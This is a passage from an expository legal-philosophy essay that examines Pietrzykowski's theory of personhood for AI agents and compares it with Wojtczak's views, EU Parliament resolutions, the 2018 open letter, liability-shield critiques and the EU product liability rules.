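These are good reasons never to make a human being pass a test of mental ability, but they don't justify refusing protection to a machine that has a mind, and Pietrzykowski doesn't use them that way. Under inclusive humanism, being human is enough for personhood but isn't required. A non-human would have to show that it had the relevant mental abilities, but nobody could challenge a human being's status by proving that those abilities were missing.

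A critic could object that courts would still develop a test for who counts as a person, which somebody might later want to apply to humans. Pietrzykowski's absolute rule for human beings would legally bar that, though a later parliament could repeal the rule.

Pietrzykowski suggests presuming that animals and hybrids are non-personal subjects, unless evidence shows that they have greater abilities. He proposes no such presumption for artificial agents. Presumably the law would treat them as things at first, and anyone representing an agent would first have to prove that it could feel. Because an agent could imitate feeling without having it, the burden of proof might decide most cases.

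Anyone assessing an AI agent would also have to decide whether to assess the model, a single running copy, or the character that the copy is playing. Pietrzykowski allows a being to qualify through its own abilities or those of its kind. Kinds are reasonably clear among animals but less so among AI systems. GPT-4.5, for example, passed the Turing test with one set of instructions and failed it with another.

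### A person or a non-personal subject?

It is unclear whether an agent that qualified would be a non-personal subject or a full person, because the same agent seems to fit both categories. Pietrzykowski writes that non-personal subjects would mainly be animals, but might one day also include hybrids, cyborgs and artificial agents far more advanced than those of 2016. He explains that he means beings whose behaviour would justify ascribing to them abilities comparable to those of human persons. But he also says that non-humans with sufficiently developed abilities of this sort could be full persons.

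The choice would matter a great deal to the agent. If it were a non-personal subject, its keeper could delete it for a strong enough reason. As a person, it would have the highest status the law offers.

The passage probably places advanced agents in the lower, non-personal category by mistake, since Pietrzykowski says earlier in the same chapter that this category is unsuitable for beings with the psychological traits of a person. It could also be read as caution, with advanced agents starting in the lower category until someone proves that they belong in the higher one.

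An agent that reasons and talks like a person but feels nothing would be neither a person nor a non-personal subject. Non-humans need sentience to be non-personal subjects, and Pietrzykowski's idea of a person combines sentience with self-awareness and the ability to plan a life. Such an agent could have at most electronic personhood, however clever it was. Anyone who thinks today's language models are intelligent but have no experiences would put them in this group.

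### Wojtczak's objection

Sylwia Wojtczak, a legal scholar at the University of Łódź, argued in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity* (2021) that sentience and reason are not the criteria for being a subject of law, and she thinks lawyers should stop looking for them. She connected the two with Pietrzykowski's passive and active capacities. In her view, comparisons between AI and animals or companies assume a single ranking with humans at the top, in which a being's rank determines its rights. Yet the law recognises humans who have little sentience or reason, and some countries recognise rivers. Nobody has access to another's experience either, so lawyers would argue endlessly about where to set a threshold.

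She proposes presence in social life as the criterion. A subject need not be active to be present. She points out that if a man in a coma no longer counted as part of the social network, his wife would stop being his siblings' sister-in-law. Society must also value the participant, whether for its own sake or for its usefulness. Roman slaves had a narrow legal status because their owners' society valued them only for their usefulness.

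Autonomy matters much less on this account than on Pietrzykowski's. Even a fully self-driving car is just a means of travel, but a chatbot under human supervision plays a social role if it can talk somebody into signing a contract. Since AI already keeps older people company, Wojtczak considers some legal status for it unavoidable, though that status could be very limited. She and Paweł Księżak wanted the law to recognise AI as the author of its creative work, with narrow rights. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity* (2023) would confine AI's status to the areas where its social role justifies one.

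Much of this is compatible with Pietrzykowski's view. He agrees that a legislature can recognise companies and rivers, which have no minds, and he also refuses to make human status depend on ability. For him, sentience matters only when the reason for recognition is moral. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* discusses Wojtczak's objection to the ladder, then considers a broad category of subjects that includes both persons and non-personal subjects, much like Pietrzykowski's.

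Pietrzykowski and Wojtczak disagree about beings that have interests but no place in society. Wojtczak notes that where people accepted the killing of newborns, the dead children did not count as heirs or appear in family trees, and their existence left no trace. Their absence from social life may well explain why they had no legal status. But if presence in social life is the criterion, it is hard to say that the law failed them. Pietrzykowski can say that it did, because it ignored interests they plainly had.

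The same difficulty would arise with a sentient program that ran in a laboratory and never spoke to anyone. A popular companion robot without feelings would be the opposite case. Wojtczak thinks users might come to value an AI for its own sake even if it only imitated feelings convincingly, and her criterion could then support giving it legal status. She may be right about what will persuade legislatures. But if nothing can go well or badly for the robot, a law meant to protect it would benefit only the people who are fond of it.

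## How does his view compare with the European debate on electronic personhood?

The most prominent official text on electronic personhood is the European Parliament's resolution of 16 February 2017, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study six possible solutions before proposing a law on liability for robots. The last was "creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run", which would make at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution did not create any law, and the Commission could reject the idea.

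The other five options concerned insurance, compensation funds and registration. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as drivers insure cars. People who paid into a compensation fund might get limited liability in return. Each robot would have a number in a public register, where anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage. These measures resemble the terms Pietrzykowski attaches to electronic personhood, but Parliament listed them as separate options that could work without personhood.

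Parliament also described the problem much as he does. Its members reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it is a simple tool, and that the traditional rules would then fail to identify who has to pay for the damage it causes. They defined autonomy as the ability to make and carry out decisions without outside control, and called it purely technological. A robot can have this ability without choosing its own goals, so it could be what Pietrzykowski calls an autonomic agent. But they also acknowledged that the law could make manufacturers, owners or users strictly liable, which means liable even without fault. Such a rule identifies who has to pay, so the gap they described exists only where no legislature has adopted one.

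The two proposals differ in scope and timing. Pietrzykowski treats programs and robots alike, and his main example is trading bots, which Parliament's definition of a smart robot leaves out because it requires "at least a minor physical support". Parliament also stated that for the time being a human must be responsible. According to Cato Unbound's *A Gradual Way Forward* (2018), Mady Delvaux, who steered the resolution through Parliament, saw electronic personality as a question for the coming decades. Pietrzykowski thought that agents were already autonomous enough to justify looking for a way to give them legal personality.

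In an earlier motion, Parliament's legal affairs committee had asked whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. Parliament dropped this list from the adopted text but kept the questions of how robots fit the existing legal categories and whether the law needs a new one. The text therefore no longer presents companies and animals as comparable models for a robot. Pietrzykowski's distinction also separates the two, since the law might treat a robot like a company for convenience even if the robot has nothing in common with an animal.

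He published his essay before the vote, but it is unclear whether it came out before the committee's first draft, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), dated 31 May. He took the term from legal articles of 2004 and 2010 and does not mention Parliament where he discusses it. His English book came out in mid-2018, more than a year after the vote, but neither Pietrzykowski's *Introduction* (2018) nor the book's chapter on artificial agents lists the resolution in its references. These texts show no sign of influence in either direction.

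### The open letter of 2018

Parliament's idea drew criticism even from a study for its own legal affairs committee, which called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate", according to Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. Then, in spring 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 people from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics signed it, according to *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018).

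One of the robotics experts' technical complaints was that Parliament had "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how far they can teach themselves, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. This is less convincing now as a description of what machines can do. It is stronger as a legal point, because a robot's unpredictability need not make it any harder for a legislature to decide who should pay. The technical complaint is less of a problem for Pietrzykowski's pragmatic case than for Parliament's, since his needs only programs whose decisions nobody can foresee, and trading bots were already like that in 2016.

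The signatories also argued that robots with a status like a natural person's would have claims to things such as dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with human rights. This objection doesn't apply to electronic personhood on Pietrzykowski's terms, which would give an agent assets and debts but none of those claims. It is relevant to an agent that deserved recognition for its own sake, but under inclusive humanism every human being would still be a person, and an agent that was a non-personal subject would have only the right to have its interests weighed. The objection is more serious if the agent could be a full person, because software is easy to copy, and a million copies, each with a right to go on running, could compete with humans for electricity and money.

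According to UP' Magazine, the signatories argued that a robot's status can't be modelled on a company's, because a company has human beings who represent and direct it. This is their best argument, and it is a fair criticism of Pietrzykowski's pragmatic case, which gives nobody the job of acting for the agent. If a statute gave the user that job, the agent would also have a human acting for it, and the signatories would lose their reason for rejecting the comparison.

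They dismissed a trust, in which a trustee manages assets set aside for some purpose, on the similar ground that a human trustee would still be responsible in the end. That is a good reason to doubt that a trust would make the robot itself responsible. But Pietrzykowski wants the assets to help the people the robot harms, and the trustee's responsibility is a poor reason to doubt that a fund would do that.

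### Electronic persons as liability shields

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a more detailed case against electronic persons in 2017. Like Pietrzykowski, they hold that a legal system can confer legal personality on almost anything, and that it can consist of a few rights and duties rather than the full set. They object that giving electronic persons legal duties achieves little if nobody can enforce them.

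Their main historical example is the International Tin Council, an organisation through which governments tried to control the price of tin. The Council ran up large debts, and when the price collapsed in 1985 it could not pay them. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but the House of Lords held in 1989 that the states were not liable. Courts only rarely make a company's owners pay its debts, and a court faced with a new type of legal person has no precedents to rely on.

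Bryson and her co-authors expected people to exploit electronic persons in the same way. A firm could assign its riskiest work to a robot with little money, then leave the victims to sue the robot. They also worried that if no human directed a robot any longer, victims might have nobody else to sue. Once a robot's money runs out, a court has no other way to hold it accountable, whereas a human being could be sent to prison, for instance.

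This objection concerns the pragmatic ground, and Pietrzykowski's conditions answer part of it. Victims could use the register to find out who uses the robot and who made it, and a minimum level of assets would prevent a firm from registering a robot that has none. But the robot could lose those assets later, as a company can lose its share capital. Only back-up liability, which he leaves optional, fully removes the shield. If the user bore it, the user's losses would again be unlimited, as under the tool model. Making the producer pay would protect both the user and the victim, but the law could do that without making the robot a legal person.

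The shield matters much more in accidents than in contracts. Suppose a delivery robot with a fund of 50,000 euros injures a cyclist, who needs 200,000 euros for treatment and lost earnings. A business selling to the robot could have looked up the fund and refused to give the robot more credit than the fund could cover. The cyclist had no such choice and, without insurance or back-up liability, would be 150,000 euros short.

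Parliament had already said in its 2017 resolution that a future law should not restrict compensation for harm other than property damage merely because a non-human agent caused it. Making an electronic person with a limited fund solely liable would fail that condition in the cyclist's case. Pietrzykowski mentions compulsory insurance when he discusses separate funds, and his best answer would be to require insurance that covers injuries.

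Bryson and her co-authors doubted that robots would ever have moral rights, and questioned whether anyone should build robots that do. They concluded that synthetic beings should never become persons "either in law or fact". Pietrzykowski's rule concerns what we owe such a being once it exists, so he could agree that it would be better not to build one. They disagree about what should happen if somebody does. He thinks the being's interests would give lawmakers a moral reason to recognise it. Bryson and her co-authors argued that even if it had moral rights, lawmakers would first have to check for conflicts with the rights of existing persons. If the competing moral rights had equal weight, they would favour humans, a preference they openly call speciesism. Pietrzykowski also accepts a small dose of species chauvinism, but he uses it to keep all humans equal before the law rather than to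 break ties.

Zevenbergen et al. (2018) proposed five necessary conditions for AI personhood (technological, economic, legal, moral and social) and found that AI did not meet them. If all five apply to every form of legal personality, their test is stricter than Pietrzykowski's view that an electronic person, like a company, needs no moral claim of its own.

### Kurki's three contexts

Visa Kurki, Pietrzykowski's former co-editor, divides the question more finely in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019). He separates three contexts in which people ask whether an AI could be a legal person: ultimate value (whether it matters for its own sake), responsibility (whether it can answer for harm), and commerce (whether it can take a more independent part in trade).

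Pietrzykowski's moral ground belongs to the context of ultimate value. His pragmatic ground covers both commerce and responsibility, and Kurki's division shows why combining them is a weakness. In the commercial case, the trading agent's partners choose to deal with it, so a register and a limited fund can help them decide how much to risk. The cyclist's case is about responsibility, and there a limited fund protects the robot's owner at the victim's expense. Pietrzykowski wants one set of rules to handle unforeseen contracts and unforeseen damage, but most of his terms suit only the contracts. A legislature could reasonably give agents legal capacities in commerce and still hold humans liable for every accident.

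### What the EU did instead

Parliament abandoned electronic personhood in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI. It now considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It wanted operators of high-risk systems to carry insurance and to be strictly liable for up to two million euros for death or injury and up to one million for property damage.

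This is the solution Pietrzykowski had set aside as inefficient, but with a limit on what the operator can lose, so his complaint about unlimited losses doesn't apply. The limit raises the same problem as a small fund, since a badly injured victim could need more than two million euros. But the limit would be the same for every operator, and none could lower it by putting less money into a robot.

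The lawyers Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) objected to Parliament's refusal in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, and asked when a new technology needs new law and when it is better to patch existing law. Pietrzykowski would probably have agreed with them, since he thought that treating agents as tools would become more of a fiction as the agents improved. But if a patch reliably compensates victims, it is hard to improve on it by making the agent a legal person.

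The Commission did not follow Parliament's plan. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. This would have helped against careless companies whose complicated technology made their fault hard to prove, but it would not have closed the gap Pietrzykowski describes, in which nobody was careless. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

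The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Producers are liable for defects even if they were not careless. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely, though the producer may rebut the presumption.

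The cyclist would therefore have a good claim against the robot's producer if the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. This claim doesn't require an electronic person or depend on a fund that could run out. However, a robot can meet that safety standard and still hit somebody. Producers can also generally avoid liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which may matter for a system that develops unexpected behaviour. In these cases the victim may still go uncompensated under the directive, although national rules can help. Strict liability for operators, as Parliament proposed in 2020, would cover most of these cases.

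The directive does not cover Pietrzykowski's commercial cases. It compensates only human beings, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A coffee supplier whose customer disowns an agent's order gets nothing from it, and neither does a family whose agent booked the wrong hotel. Those losses fall under contract law, which usually treats the agent's act as the user's. The remaining gap therefore mainly concerns whether users should bear the cost of their agents' bad bargains. Lawmakers can settle that with a rule about consumers and sellers, whether or not the agent is a legal person.

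### Personhood proposals since 2025

Some American states have prohibited legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so first, in a statute that also covers animals, inanimate objects and the natural environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. Such laws group animals with AI, but Pietrzykowski would treat the two very differently, since he thinks animals have a moral claim to recognition now and present-day AI agents have none.

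Among recent proposals, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, is the closest to Pietrzykowski's case for electronic persons. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, and they think lawmakers can grant some of these without the rest. An AI agent could receive just enough to make contracts and face sanctions, without anyone first deciding whether it is conscious. This fits well with Pietrzykowski's minimal definition of a subject of law, which requires only one right or duty.

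Leibo and colleagues reject the search for a single essential property that makes something a person. Pietrzykowski also rejects it for companies, but he thinks a being with experiences has a claim on lawmakers whether or not recognising it would solve anybody's problem. He can therefore criticise a society that ignores such a being because it is convenient to do so. A purely pragmatic account has more trouble explaining what that society would be doing wrong, but it can avoid having to find out whether a machine has experiences, which Pietrzykowski's generalised Turing test does not settle.

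In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard draw a distinction that closely matches Pietrzykowski's between a status that serves other people and one that protects its holder. They compare three options: keeping AI systems as objects, creating fictional persons like companies for them, and recognising some of them as non-fictional persons with a legal identity. Lawmakers could adjust or remove the rights of fictional persons, but could not set aside the rights that would come with a legal identity, such as due process and freedom from slavery.

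They think the legal category of object is adequate for the systems of 2025, whereas Pietrzykowski was ready to consider company-like personality for much simpler agents in 2016. For some advanced future systems, they tentatively favour legal identity, and they think fictional personhood would not last or suit the purpose. Pietrzykowski could accept that, since electronic personhood was never meant to protect the agent.

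They also expect hybrid approaches to make the law less coherent, which would count against Pietrzykowski's non-personal subjects if these are a hybrid in their sense. The all-or-nothing view has some support in the courts. In a 2015 case about two chimpanzees, a New York judge held that the law recognises no position between having personhood and lacking it. Pietrzykowski agrees that this describes current law, but he considers it a defect and wants to fix it. For a system that can suffer but cannot plan a life or understand a contract, his intermediate category seems a better fit than either treating it as an object or giving it the full rights of a legal person.
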